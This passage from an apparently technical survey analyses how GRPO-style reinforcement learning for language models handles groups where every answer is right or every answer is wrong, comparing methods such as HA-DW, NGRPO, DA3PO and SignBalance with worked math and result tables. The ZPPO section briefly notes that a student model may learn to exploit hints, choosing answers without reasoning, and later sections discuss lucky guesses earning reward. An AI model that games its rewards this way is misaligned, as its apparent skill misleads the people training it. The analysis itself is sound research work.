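With groups of eight, a prompt whose accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41, while one whose accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001. The second prompt improved more, but its groups will soon be all correct. Aperture samples high-scoring prompts more often during the main run and still gives every other prompt some chance of being drawn.

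On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Aperture raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. Combining it with dynamic sampling raised accuracy to 40.1%. The trial run and the extra attempts required 14.7% as many completions as the main run. But Aperture matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy after 68.5% of training, so it still needed fewer completions to get there. The scores depend on the model, group size and reward, so they need rechecking when any of these changes.

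More mixed groups do not always produce a better final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that stores prompts with useful reward differences in a buffer and reuses them. The method greatly reduced the number of unanimous groups and sped up early progress, but accuracy levelled off at the same level as the baseline's.

### What a unanimous group can teach

A group whose completions are all wrong or all correct shows whether the model is failing or succeeding on the prompt, but not which completion is better. To learn from such a group, a training method has to bring in information from outside it.

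The simplest outside information is a fixed standard, under which a wrong answer is bad even if every other answer is wrong too. Suppose every completion in an all-wrong group gets the advantage −a. As derived earlier, the average of ∇ log π over incorrect completions is −∇p/(1 − p). Since a group is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, these penalties add

(1 − p)^G · (−a) · (−∇p/(1 − p)) = a · (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p

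to the expected update. This points towards a higher success rate, even though nothing ranks the completions. By the same reasoning, an advantage of +a in all-correct groups adds a · p^(G−1) · ∇p. On average, then, fixed rewards and penalties merely give very hard and very easy prompts more weight.

Single updates are much less reliable than their average. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A with probability 0.90, wrong answer B with probability 0.09 and the correct answer with probability 0.01. In 43% of groups of eight, every completion gives A. If the model uses a softmax, penalizing A by lowering its logit by 0.5 reduces its probability to 0.845. B's probability rises to 0.139 and the correct answer's only to 0.015, so B receives nine tenths of the probability A loses. If the model has practically no chance of answering correctly, the penalty only moves probability from one wrong answer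 to another.

Fixed penalties can also destabilise training. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined PSR-NSR, an earlier method that gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1 and every correct one 0.1. In one of their runs, the number of wrong answers rose sharply as the number of fully solved questions fell sharply. They found that a larger penalty relative to the reward made training less stable, while a smaller one reduced exploration.

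### Weighting tokens by entropy: RL-ZVP

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, combines a fixed standard with information about individual tokens. It uses the entropy Hₜ of the model's predictions at each token t, which is high where the model was undecided about what to write next and low where it was nearly certain. In unanimous groups, the advantage of a token is

- α · Hₜ if all completions are correct
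- −α · (H_max − Hₜ) if all completions are wrong

where H_max is the highest entropy in that completion and α is a small constant, usually 0.1. Mixed groups keep their ordinary GRPO advantages.

For example, suppose three tokens in a completion have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. Their advantages are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 in an all-correct group, and −0.19, −0.15 and 0 in an all-wrong group. Le and colleagues want to reward the decisions that shape a successful argument, but leave the model free to revisit them after a failure.

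Using the same number of completions as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the larger one. It also beat dynamic sampling on both models with the same number of updates, even though dynamic sampling used more completions.

Their further tests on the smaller model suggest that the method needs careful tuning. On three benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8% and RL-ZVP 49.9%. Setting α to 0.05 or 0.3 removed the gain, with averages of 46.8% and 45.8%. Replacing the entropy weights with advantages of +1 and −1 gave 46.9%, and Le and colleagues conclude that the entropy weights are essential. But advantages of ±1 are much larger than most of the values they replaced, so the size of the updates may explain part of the difference.

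Entropy measures uncertainty, not correctness. In an all-wrong group, RL-ZVP penalises the most confident tokens most, including those in correct routine steps. The harm is limited because a token with a probability close to 1 has a very small gradient. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes a token-level signal called contrastive disagreement as a better guide to whether a token is correct. When training used only unanimous groups, this signal outperformed RL-ZVP by an average of 3.2 points.

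*EchoRL* deals only with all-correct groups. It describes a module that selects parts of verified answers and trains on them again, on the view that the model can still learn from some of these answers.

### Adding an imaginary success: NGRPO

Nan and colleagues wanted to penalise all-wrong groups without the instability of fixed penalties. Their method, NGRPO, adds an imaginary completion with the maximum reward to every group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages become

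correct: √((G − k)/(k + 1))  incorrect: −√((k + 1)/(G − k))

Adding an imaginary correct completion to an all-wrong group of eight gives each real completion an advantage of −1/√8 ≈ −0.35. If one of the eight is correct, the addition lowers its advantage from 2.65 to 1.87 and each incorrect completion's from −0.38 to −0.53. Nan and colleagues' example has slightly smaller numbers, consistent with using the sample standard deviation rather than the population one used here. An all-correct group still has zero advantages, because the imaginary completion scores the same as the real ones.

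NGRPO assumes that a perfect score is possible, which is information from outside the group. If a question is faulty or its answer key is wrong, this assumption is false, and NGRPO discourages answers that may be good. Ordinary GRPO would ignore such a group. The advantages also no longer add up to zero, so they constantly push the model away from its own answers. To keep training stable, NGRPO sets a tighter clipping limit for negative advantages (0.16) than for positive ones (0.24).

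Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. On AIME 2025, pass@1 was 10.9% with NGRPO and 10.0% with both GRPO and DAPO. Pass@256 was 60.0% with NGRPO and 53.3% with the other two, a difference of two questions out of 30.

Most of NGRPO's improvement over GRPO came from its new clipping limits and the changed advantages in mixed groups. On a combined measure of accuracy from one to 256 attempts, NGRPO beat GRPO by 2.95 points on AIME 2025 and 5.05 points on AMC, another competition. A version that left out all-wrong groups but kept the other changes beat GRPO by 2.21 and 3.33 points, so learning from all-wrong groups added only 0.74 and 1.72 points.

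### Making the group mixed: temperature and hints

Another approach changes how the model generates completions so that fewer groups have identical scores. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes ERPO, which raises the sampling temperature for prompts that have stopped producing a training signal. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common and may lead to a rare success or failure, but it cannot supply an idea that the model has almost no chance of generating.

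When every completion in a group is wrong, a stronger model can supply a correct answer. The direct way is to add this teacher's answer to the student's group, where it would get a large positive advantage. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* that such an answer is usually far from anything the student would write, so training on it makes the student drift. Their method, ZPPO, puts the teacher's answer in the prompt instead.

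ZPPO applies to questions that the student gets wrong more than half the time. It rewrites them in two ways:

- One version adds a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, in random order and without saying which is which.
- The other lists the student's wrong answers with summaries of the reasoning behind them, and says that they are all wrong.

The student then generates a new group of completions for the rewritten prompt, and the trainer scores them as usual. Since the student wrote every completion, a group with mixed scores gives ordinary advantages. The original question stays in a buffer for further practice until the student solves it at least half the time or newer questions displace it.

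Lee and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The smallest student averaged 41.0% on 16 image benchmarks before training, 45.5% after GRPO with the same kind of buffer, and 50.3% after ZPPO. ZPPO also beat GRPO by 33.1% to 28.7% on ten text-only benchmarks outside the training material. Larger students gained less, and the 9-billion-parameter one scored only 2.8 points higher on the image benchmarks than before training.

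The student may learn to use hints instead of solving problems. Given one right and one wrong answer, a student that copies either at random will be correct half the time. The group will then contain both right and wrong completions, but the advantages will reward picking the right answer rather than working it out. Lee and colleagues tested their models without hints, so at least part of what the students learned carried over to ordinary questions. Unlike GRPO, the method also needs a capable teacher and generates extra groups for the rewritten questions.

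### Amplifying rare successes: DA3PO

Even a mixed group on a hard prompt may contain only one success. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling makes poor use of these rare successes. Their method, DA3PO, keeps dynamic sampling but doubles the advantage of every correct completion in a group where fewer than half are correct.

Their argument starts from the average advantage of a correct completion. In ordinary GRPO, this average includes the zeros from all-correct groups. A correct completion lands in such a group with probability p^(G−1), so removing these groups multiplies its average advantage by

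1/(1 − p^(G−1))

For incorrect completions, the factor is 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, the factors are 1.00 for correct completions and 1.92 for incorrect ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that, on hard prompts, dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its observed mistakes rather than build on its successes.

The formulas are right, but this conclusion does not follow from them. At p = 0.1, discarding all-wrong groups also raises the share of correct completions from 10% to 17.6% and lowers the share of incorrect ones from 90% to 82.4%. Once these shares are included, the total push from correct completions and the total push from incorrect ones grow by the same factor, 1.76. Dynamic sampling does not change the advantages within any mixed group, so they still add up to zero.

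DA3PO does change that balance. In a group with one success in eight, it raises the correct completion's advantage from 2.65 to 5.29 and leaves the seven incorrect completions' advantages at −0.38. Like the methods in the previous section, it gives hard prompts more weight. Before any filtering, the difficulty weight at p = 0.05 in large groups rises from 4.6 to 8.9. This extra weight may explain DA3PO's results better than a flaw in dynamic sampling does.

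Gan and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps with groups of 16 and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| DAPO | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| DA3PO, advantages × 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| DA3PO, advantages × 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| DA3PO, advantages × 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

DA3PO beat DAPO at every setting. With doubled advantages, it also raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts, from 55.9% to 62.1% for the smaller model, so its accuracy gains did not come from narrowing the range of solutions. But Gan and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, and they used AIME 2024 both to monitor training and as one of the seven test benchmarks. This may have inflated all the scores somewhat.

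The drop at 2.5 shows that rare successes can receive too much weight. Gan and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive because they produce fewer correct answers to hard prompts. A rare success may also be a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single correct answer among 16 already gets an advantage of 3.87, however the model arrived at it. DA3PO would raise this to 7.75.

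## The view that advantages are biased in the groups that teach

GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, because the advantages are all zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this selection distorts the advantages, and that the model therefore learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

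Their standard of comparison is r − p, the advantage a completion would have if the success rate were known. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, GRPO uses r − k/G. The error is therefore p − k/G, the same for every completion in the group. Over all groups it averages zero, since k/G equals p on average. On a hard prompt, however, nearly all the unanimous groups are all wrong and have a mean of zero. Setting them aside raises the average of the groups that remain:

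average group mean in mixed groups = (p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The expected mean reward of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, is the average mean over all groups minus the contribution of all-correct groups, divided by the probability that a group is mixed. If the probability p of a correct answer is 0.1 and groups have eight answers, a group is mixed with probability 0.57, and the average mean of the mixed groups is 0.1/0.57 = 0.176. The baseline in these groups is therefore too high by 0.076 on average, which makes the advantages too low by the same amount. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low on average and the advantages are too high.

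| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average mean of mixed groups | Average error of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.149 | −0.099 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.176 | −0.076 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.278 | −0.028 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.824 | +0.076 |

Yang and colleagues prove that the sign of the average error always follows this pattern, and that the average error is zero only at p = 0.5. A mixed group of eight has a mean of at least 0.125, so on very hard prompts, where p is below 0.125, every such group overstates p. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, a mixed group of up to eight completions overstates p more than 78% of the time.

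Larger groups quickly remove the error, except on prompts with p very close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.1, it shrinks from −0.076 with eight completions to −0.023 with 16 and about −0.0001 with 64.

The claim has narrowed since the paper's first version in January 2026, which called the group-relative advantage "inherently biased" even though its theorem covered only mixed groups. That theorem also compared the average advantage in mixed groups with the true advantage of a particular completion. This cannot be right as written, because the advantages in every group sum to zero, so their average is zero at any success rate. The revised proof averages the error instead, and states that the average error is zero when all groups are included.

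### HA-DW

The proposed remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how hard the prompt looks. Difficulty is measured against an anchor C, a running estimate of the model's average success rate over recent batches. After each batch, the anchor moves part of the way towards the share of that batch's completions that were correct. It moves further when its recent values have varied a lot, as they tend to early in training.

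Yang and colleagues define the factor through several signs and absolute values, but it reduces to two cases:

correct completion: λ · exp(C − k/G)

incorrect completion: λ · exp(k/G − C)

λ is a constant, set to 1.3 in the best run. Suppose the anchor is 0.5 and one of eight completions is correct. The correct completion's normalised advantage rises from 2.65 to 5.00, and each incorrect one's shrinks from −0.38 to −0.34. If seven are correct instead, the incorrect completion's advantage goes from −2.65 to −5.00 and each correct one's from 0.38 to 0.34. HA-DW therefore gives more weight to whichever outcome is rare in a group, and the group's advantages no longer sum to zero.

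Yang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH questions with groups of eight responses. They added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | with HA-DW | GSPO | with HA-DW | DAPO | with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
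| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 28.1 |

HA-DW improved 42 of the 45 individual benchmark scores. In a comparison of five GRPO runs with HA-DW and five without it on Qwen3-4B, the gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2025 to 3.2 on AMC 2023, and all were statistically significant. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest questions and changed little on the others.

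Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. GRPO with 16 completions per prompt averaged 47.0, below HA-DW with eight. HA-DW tends to produce longer answers, but when both methods stopped after generating 120 million tokens, it still scored 48.0 to GRPO's 46.5. On tests of instruction following, science questions and tool use, the average gain ranged from zero to 2.3 points.

HA-DW depends on a reliable grader. When Yang and colleagues reversed some of the rewards on hard prompts during training, its lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. This is to be expected, because HA-DW amplifies rare successes, and some of those were now grading errors.

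These are solid results for a small change to the code. Whether they come from removing a bias is a separate matter.

### Correct and incorrect completions separately

The average error of −0.076 combines two very different cases. The revised paper gives a formula for each, and for p = 0.1 with groups of eight they work out as follows:

| Completion | Ideal advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
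|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Incorrect | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.0875 |

A correct completion of this prompt is almost always in a mixed group, because the group is unanimous only if the other seven completions are also correct. Selecting mixed groups therefore barely changes its expected advantage. That advantage is 7/8 × 0.9 = 0.7875 rather than 0.9 because the group mean includes the completion's own reward. The factor of 7/8 is the same at every success rate.

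For an incorrect completion, the other seven in its group also fail 48% of the time, which makes its advantage zero. In the remaining 52% of cases, its advantage averages −0.168. The average over both cases is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the ideal. Incorrect completions account for about three quarters of the −0.076. Their larger penalties in mixed groups make up for the absence of any penalty in all-wrong groups.

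Even within mixed groups, the direction of the error doesn't hold for every completion. With groups of eight, incorrect completions are penalized too much only when p is below about 0.26. When p is between about 0.26 and 0.5, self-inclusion outweighs the selection effect, and the penalty is slightly too small.

The expected update depends on the averages over all groups. Weighting the average gradients of correct and incorrect completions, ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p), by how often each occurs gives

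expected update = (average advantage if correct − average advantage if incorrect) · ∇p

For p = 0.1 this is (0.7875 + 0.0875)∇p = 0.875∇p. The multiple is the same at every success rate, so hard prompts lose no weight relative to easy ones.

Using the exact success rate p to compute r − p in every mixed group, while still skipping unanimous groups, would remove the error that Yang and colleagues describe. But the expected update would become 0.952∇p at p = 0.1 and 0.992∇p at p = 0.5, a slight penalty on hard prompts that the group mean avoids. At p = 0.1, completions in all-wrong groups would have had advantages of −0.1, and skipping those groups loses their part of the update. Advantages that are right on average in mixed groups therefore give prompts the wrong relative weights over all of training.

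Yang and colleagues defend their focus on mixed groups by noting that unanimous groups don't change the model. Leaving out unanimous groups doesn't affect the sum of the updates, but it does raise or lower the average advantage, because their zero advantages are no longer counted in the average. The size of this change depends on the prompt.

*ANCORA* describes the opposite case, the basic MaxRL rule, which averages ∇ log π over correct completions only. In groups with at least one correct completion, this average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p. Over all groups, its expected value is that gradient multiplied by the probability of at least one correct completion, which is 0.57 for p = 0.1 and eight completions. Whether an estimator is biased therefore depends on both its target and which groups are included in the average. A training run adds up the contributions from all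 sampled prompts, including zeros, so the average over all groups determines its expected course.

A related difficulty is that k can be measured during training, but p can't. To check their theory, Yang and colleagues took 50 MATH prompts that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly once in eight attempts and sampled 128 completions for each. Only 24 prompts had fewer than 16 successes, a measured success rate below one in eight. For prompts from DAPO-Math-17k, the figure was 15 out of 50. For the remaining prompts, the original group had not overstated the success rate, and had often understated it. The theorem describes prompts with a known low p, but groups with one success also include unlucky draws from easier prompts. HA-DW judges difficulty by k/G, so it cannot distinguish these easier prompts from hard ones.

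### Discarding groups and drawing new prompts

Dynamic sampling replaces unanimous groups with new ones, so the whole batch consists of mixed groups. The averages in mixed groups then cover everything the model trains on, but they don't by themselves show that the bias is real, because filtering also changes how often each prompt appears.

Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.1 and half have 0.5, with groups of eight and no division by the standard deviation.

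| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group is mixed | 0.570 | 0.992 |
| Share of the groups kept | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Average update per kept group | 1.536∇p | 0.882∇p |
| Share × average update | 0.560∇p | 0.560∇p |

Hard prompts supply fewer of the kept groups, but those groups have a larger effect on average, and the two differences cancel exactly. Without filtering, each half of the prompts would contribute 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375 times its gradient. Filtering multiplies both contributions by 1.28, which is 1 divided by the overall share of mixed groups, so the expected update gets larger but the relative weights of the prompts stay the same.

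*Prompts Live on an Arc* proves the general result for GRPO with the division included. Discarded groups would have contributed zero, so the kept groups have the same total contribution as all the groups drawn. By Wald's identity, the expected total equals the expected number of draws times the average contribution of one draw. The identity applies even though the number of draws is random, because the decision to stop depends only on the groups drawn so far. The paper therefore describes dynamic sampling as taking a larger step in the arcsine direction without changing the objective.

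*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, notes that filtering changes the mixture of tasks, because a task's share of the retained groups is proportional to its original share times its probability of producing a mixed group. The model may therefore train on a different mixture from the one specified. This is consistent with the previous point. In the example, the hard prompts' share of the groups falls from 50% to 36.5%, but their weight in the expected update stays equal to that of the others. A log of retained groups would therefore be a misleading measure of how much each task influences the model.

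The cancellation holds only if every group counts equally and nothing is clipped. A KL penalty applied only to kept groups would fall more heavily on prompts of medium difficulty. DAPO weights all tokens equally, so kept groups with longer completions count more.

A stricter filter that also discarded groups with one or seven successes out of eight would change the objective, because those groups do contribute to the gradient. Before the common rescaling, the weight would fall from 0.875 to 0.41 at p = 0.1, but only to 0.85 at p = 0.5. Plain dynamic sampling does not have this effect because it removes only groups that contribute nothing.

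### Resampling the same prompt

The result is different if the trainer stays with a prompt until it produces a mixed group. Every prompt then contributes one mixed group, so nothing offsets the larger average update. For mean-centred advantages, the difficulty weight becomes

((G − 1)/G) / P(mixed)

With groups of eight, this is 0.88 at p = 0.5, 1.54 at p = 0.1, 2.60 at p = 0.05 and 11.3 at p = 0.01. Easy prompts get the same increase as hard ones. Selecting mixed groups now does change what training maximises, but it gives hard prompts more weight, the opposite of the neglect that Yang and colleagues warn about. It also takes a lot of sampling, since a prompt with p = 0.01 needs 13 groups on average, or about 104 completions.

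Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) aim for this kind of reweighting in *Reinforce-Ada*. One version of their method keeps sampling a prompt until it has produced enough signal, such as a set number of correct completions. Another predicts each prompt's success rate p from earlier results, samples in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the advantages by a further 1/√p. Together these weight each prompt by 1/p, which maximises log p. Davis and Recht describe a version that achieves this objective exactly by sampling until a fixed number of completions are correct, then training only on the correct ones.

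Xiong and colleagues prefer drawing extra samples to multiplying the gradient, because no multiplier can help a group with no correct completions. They argue that many groups are unanimous because too few completions were sampled. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model partway through training, the share of prompts with only correct completions fell from 35.3% with four completions to 10.2% with 256. They report that their method converged up to twice as fast as GRPO on the same total sampling budget.

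They also object that discarding unanimous groups can stop a model from ever learning hard prompts. That objection is too strong for any prompt the model has some chance of solving. At a success probability of p = 0.01, a group of eight contains both successes and failures about 8% of the time, and the larger update from such a group compensates on average for its rarity. Progress on these prompts is still noisy because mixed groups are rare, and a short run may never produce a success.

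### What HA-DW changes

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments with filtering switched off, even for DAPO. Unanimous groups therefore counted as zeros, and the selection effect did not reduce the weight of hard prompts, so HA-DW must have helped in some other way.

Davis and Recht's result applies to advantages that depend only on a completion's own reward and the number of other successes in the group. HA-DW fits this description at each step, because its anchor comes from earlier batches and is fixed before the group is sampled. So, apart from clipping and token averaging, HA-DW can change the expected update only by changing the difficulty weight.

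With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO gives prompts at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 each 1.33 times the weight of one at p = 0.5. HA-DW with an anchor of 0.5 raises both ratios to 1.81. With an anchor of 0.7, the ratios are 2.15 for the hard prompt and 1.47 for the easy one. At both anchors, HA-DW gives the very easy prompt more relative weight than GRPO does, although Yang and colleagues describe it as suppressing easy prompts. This is because it strengthens the rare failures on that prompt more than it weakens the common successes.

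HA-DW corrects a real shortfall if the standard is GRPO with very large groups. With division by the standard deviation, small groups give hard prompts less weight than large groups would. The revised paper shows that the normalised advantage of a correct completion is too low on average whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.1, it averages 2.09 in groups of eight, but would be 3 if p were known. With very large groups, the weight at p = 0.05 is 2.29 times that at p = 0.5, and HA-DW moves the weighting of small groups toward this.

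But the large-group weighting is itself disputed, and the experiments give little sign that moving closer to it produced the gains. Doubling the group size also moves the weights that way, but it added only half a point, while HA-DW added 2.2. The best value of λ doesn't match the theory well either. At p = 0.1 with an anchor of 0.5, λ = 1 gives correct completions an average advantage of 2.87, close to the large-group value of 3, while λ = 1.3 overshoots to 3.74. Yet λ = 1.3 did better in training, averaging 48.7 against 47.4 for λ = 1.

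That difference is puzzling in any case, because λ multiplies every advantage equally, and the optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. Yet average accuracy ranged from 46.5 to 48.7 as λ varied between 0.5 and 2, though some of this spread may be chance.

A more informative test holds the anchor at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 throughout training, so that HA-DW uses no history and follows one fixed objective that differs from GRPO's. These runs averaged 48.1, 47.8 and 48.0, which is 59% to 73% of the moving anchor's improvement from 46.5 to 48.7. A different difficulty weight alone is therefore enough to get most of the gain on this model. The moving anchor adds the rest by changing that weight as the model improves.

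This makes HA-DW an alternative to F-GRPO, MaxRL and the other weightings, and its results may not carry over to every model. In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found no difficulty weighting that was best throughout. Reducing all positive advantages relative to negative ones helped, especially when the model had several attempts at each question. HA-DW also upsets the balance between positive and negative advantages, in a direction that depends on the prompt, so part of its effect may come from how it treats successes and failures within a group. A run that applied HA-DW's average difficulty weight to whole groups, leaving their advantages balanced, would separate the effect of difficulty weighting from the effect of this imbalance.

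## Rewards that depend on chance: guesses, uncertain outcomes and noisy graders

The corrections discussed so far assume that a correct completion deserved its reward. But a model may guess the right option, a search engine may time out, or a grader may misread an answer. The group mean removes this kind of luck only when the whole group shares it.

Suppose the reward of completion i is

rᵢ = qᵢ + u + eᵢ

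where qᵢ is what the completion earned, u is the effect of a chance event that hits the whole group equally, and eᵢ is the effect of one that hits only this completion. Subtracting the group mean gives

rᵢ − mean = (qᵢ − average q) + (eᵢ − average e)

Subtracting the group mean cancels the shared part u, as it would any constant added to every reward. The separate part eᵢ stays in the completion's advantage, even in a larger group, where the average of the e's is closer to zero.

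Suppose an agent plans four delivery routes that would score 5, 3, 3 and 1 on clear roads. A traffic jam lowers the score by two points.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage on clear roads | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Advantage if all four meet the jam | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Advantage if only route A meets the jam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the best route looks no better than two mediocre ones. If separate jams hit good and bad routes equally often, they make the update noisier without changing its average.

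### Agents whose environments vary

A coding agent's test server may go down, and a search agent may get different results for the same query. Suppose outages turn one reward in five into zero. If each outage affects a whole group, one group in five gets all zeros and causes no update, while the other groups are unaffected. If outages affect attempts independently, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one affected attempt. In a group of eight with four correct attempts, an outage on one of the four lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.375 and gives that attempt an advantage of −0.375, the same as the wrong attempts. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update is 80% of its normal size in both cases, but independent outages also push the model away from some correct attempts.

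A trainer can sometimes turn separate luck into shared luck by starting every attempt from the same snapshot of the environment with the same random seed. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. It works less well once attempts take different actions and so meet different events, and it is rarely possible on the live web. Sharing also has a drawback when an event favours one approach over another. If a jam blocks only the motorway, a model trained on a group of attempts that share that day learns to avoid motorways, whereas eight separate days would give a more balanced picture.

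Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a general way to separate the agent's part of a result from the environment's. They treat the environment as an imaginary second agent, "nature", which chooses what happens after each of the real agent's actions. Ignoring discounting, the total reward of an attempt is then

average reward from the starting point + sum of the agent's advantages + sum of nature's advantages

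An agent's advantage at a step is the change in expected reward caused by its action. Nature's advantage is the further change caused by what the environment does next. Suppose a search agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it answers a question correctly 40% of the time. It writes a good query, which raises its chance to 60%, and the search engine happens to return an unusually useful page, which raises it to 90%. The agent then answers correctly. The agent contributed 0.2 with the query and 0.1 with the answer, for a total of 0.3, and the environment contributed 0.3 with the page.

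A perfect per-prompt baseline would subtract only the initial 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is half skill and half luck, but GRPO would apply all of it to every token the agent wrote. Removing the luck requires estimating how likely each response from the environment was. Pan and Schölkopf train an additional model of the environment to make these estimates and test their method on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games.

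### Guesses and the spurious advantage

A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as the agent's part under this definition, because the answer key is fixed and the chosen option determines the reward. The luck is sampling noise. Wang and colleagues still object that a lucky guess gets the same large advantage as a reasoned answer. They call the part of the advantage due to guessing the "spurious advantage".

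They write the success rate as

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

where p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and p_g the probability of hitting it otherwise. With four options and p_r = 0.2, p is 0.4, and half of all correct completions are guesses. By the same kind of estimate, guesses accounted for 53% of an untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers on AQuA, a test with five options per question, and 23% on SAT mathematics questions with four.

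Guessing can also succeed on problems without listed options. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in MATH-7.5K, a common training set, by their form, and found that 55.95% came from a small set of possibilities. Guessing is harder than that figure suggests, because the category includes whole numbers from −100 to 100 and simple fractions. Weighting their estimates for each category gives a random answer of the right form only about a 1.5% chance of being correct. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking one of them at random would score about 2%, not the 20.6% that Wang and colleagues report.

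Even a small chance of guessing correctly matters on problems that the model cannot solve. If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, sixteen random guesses include at least one correct answer 54% of the time, and a correct guess is likely to get a large advantage.

Lucky guesses add noise to GRPO's updates, but the expected update favours guessing only if the model's reasoning does worse than chance. Suppose half the completions of a four-option question are guesses, which are right 25% of the time, and half are reasoned, which are right 60% of the time. With the overall success rate of 0.425 as the baseline, guesses have an average advantage of −0.175 and reasoned completions one of +0.175. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

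### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, SignBalance, that gives every correct completion an advantage of 1. Each incorrect one gets −k/(G − k), so that the advantages in a mixed group still sum to zero. In groups of 16, the two methods compare as follows:

| Correct completions | GRPO: correct | GRPO: incorrect | SignBalance: correct | SignBalance: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
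| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 1 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 1 | −3 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 1 | −15 |

SignBalance still gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning. The advantage also still depends on the group's composition, which Wang and colleagues intended to prevent. The penalty for an incorrect completion varies from −0.07 to −15, and a single incorrect completion on an easy prompt gets almost four times the penalty it would get under GRPO.

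What changes is the weight of each prompt. As before, let g₊ and g₋ be the average gradients of the correct and incorrect completions. The update for one mixed group is

(1/G) · [k · g₊ − (G − k) · k/(G − k) · g₋] = (k/G) · (g₊ − g₋)

GRPO's multiplier treats hard and easy prompts symmetrically, but SignBalance's rises steadily with the number correct, from 0.06 for one success in 16 to 0.94 for 15. In large groups this gives a difficulty weight of 1/(1 − p), which is 1.05 at p = 0.05, 2 at p = 0.5 and 20 at p = 0.95. SignBalance therefore favours easy prompts, the opposite of MaxRL, whose weight is 1/p. Taken literally, SignBalance's rule also gives every completion in an all-correct group an advantage of 1, which favours easy prompts further.

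These formulas count successes and failures within each group, as the published pseudocode does. If a trainer counted them over the whole batch instead, the rule would amount to subtracting the batch's average reward and rescaling, so prompt-level luck would again affect the advantages.

Giving hard prompts less weight reduces the influence of guesses, which make up a larger share of successes on those prompts. But it also weakens the training signal from the rare successes reached by reasoning, which F-GRPO, MaxRL and DA3PO are designed to strengthen.

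Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH and tested it on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average of eight | MATH-500 | SAT mathematics | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.02 | 48.40 | 59.38 | 31.89 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 56.60 | 65.62 | 29.53 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 55.80 | 67.19 | 30.71 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 55.40 | 71.88 | 36.22 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 53.60 | 71.88 | 35.43 |

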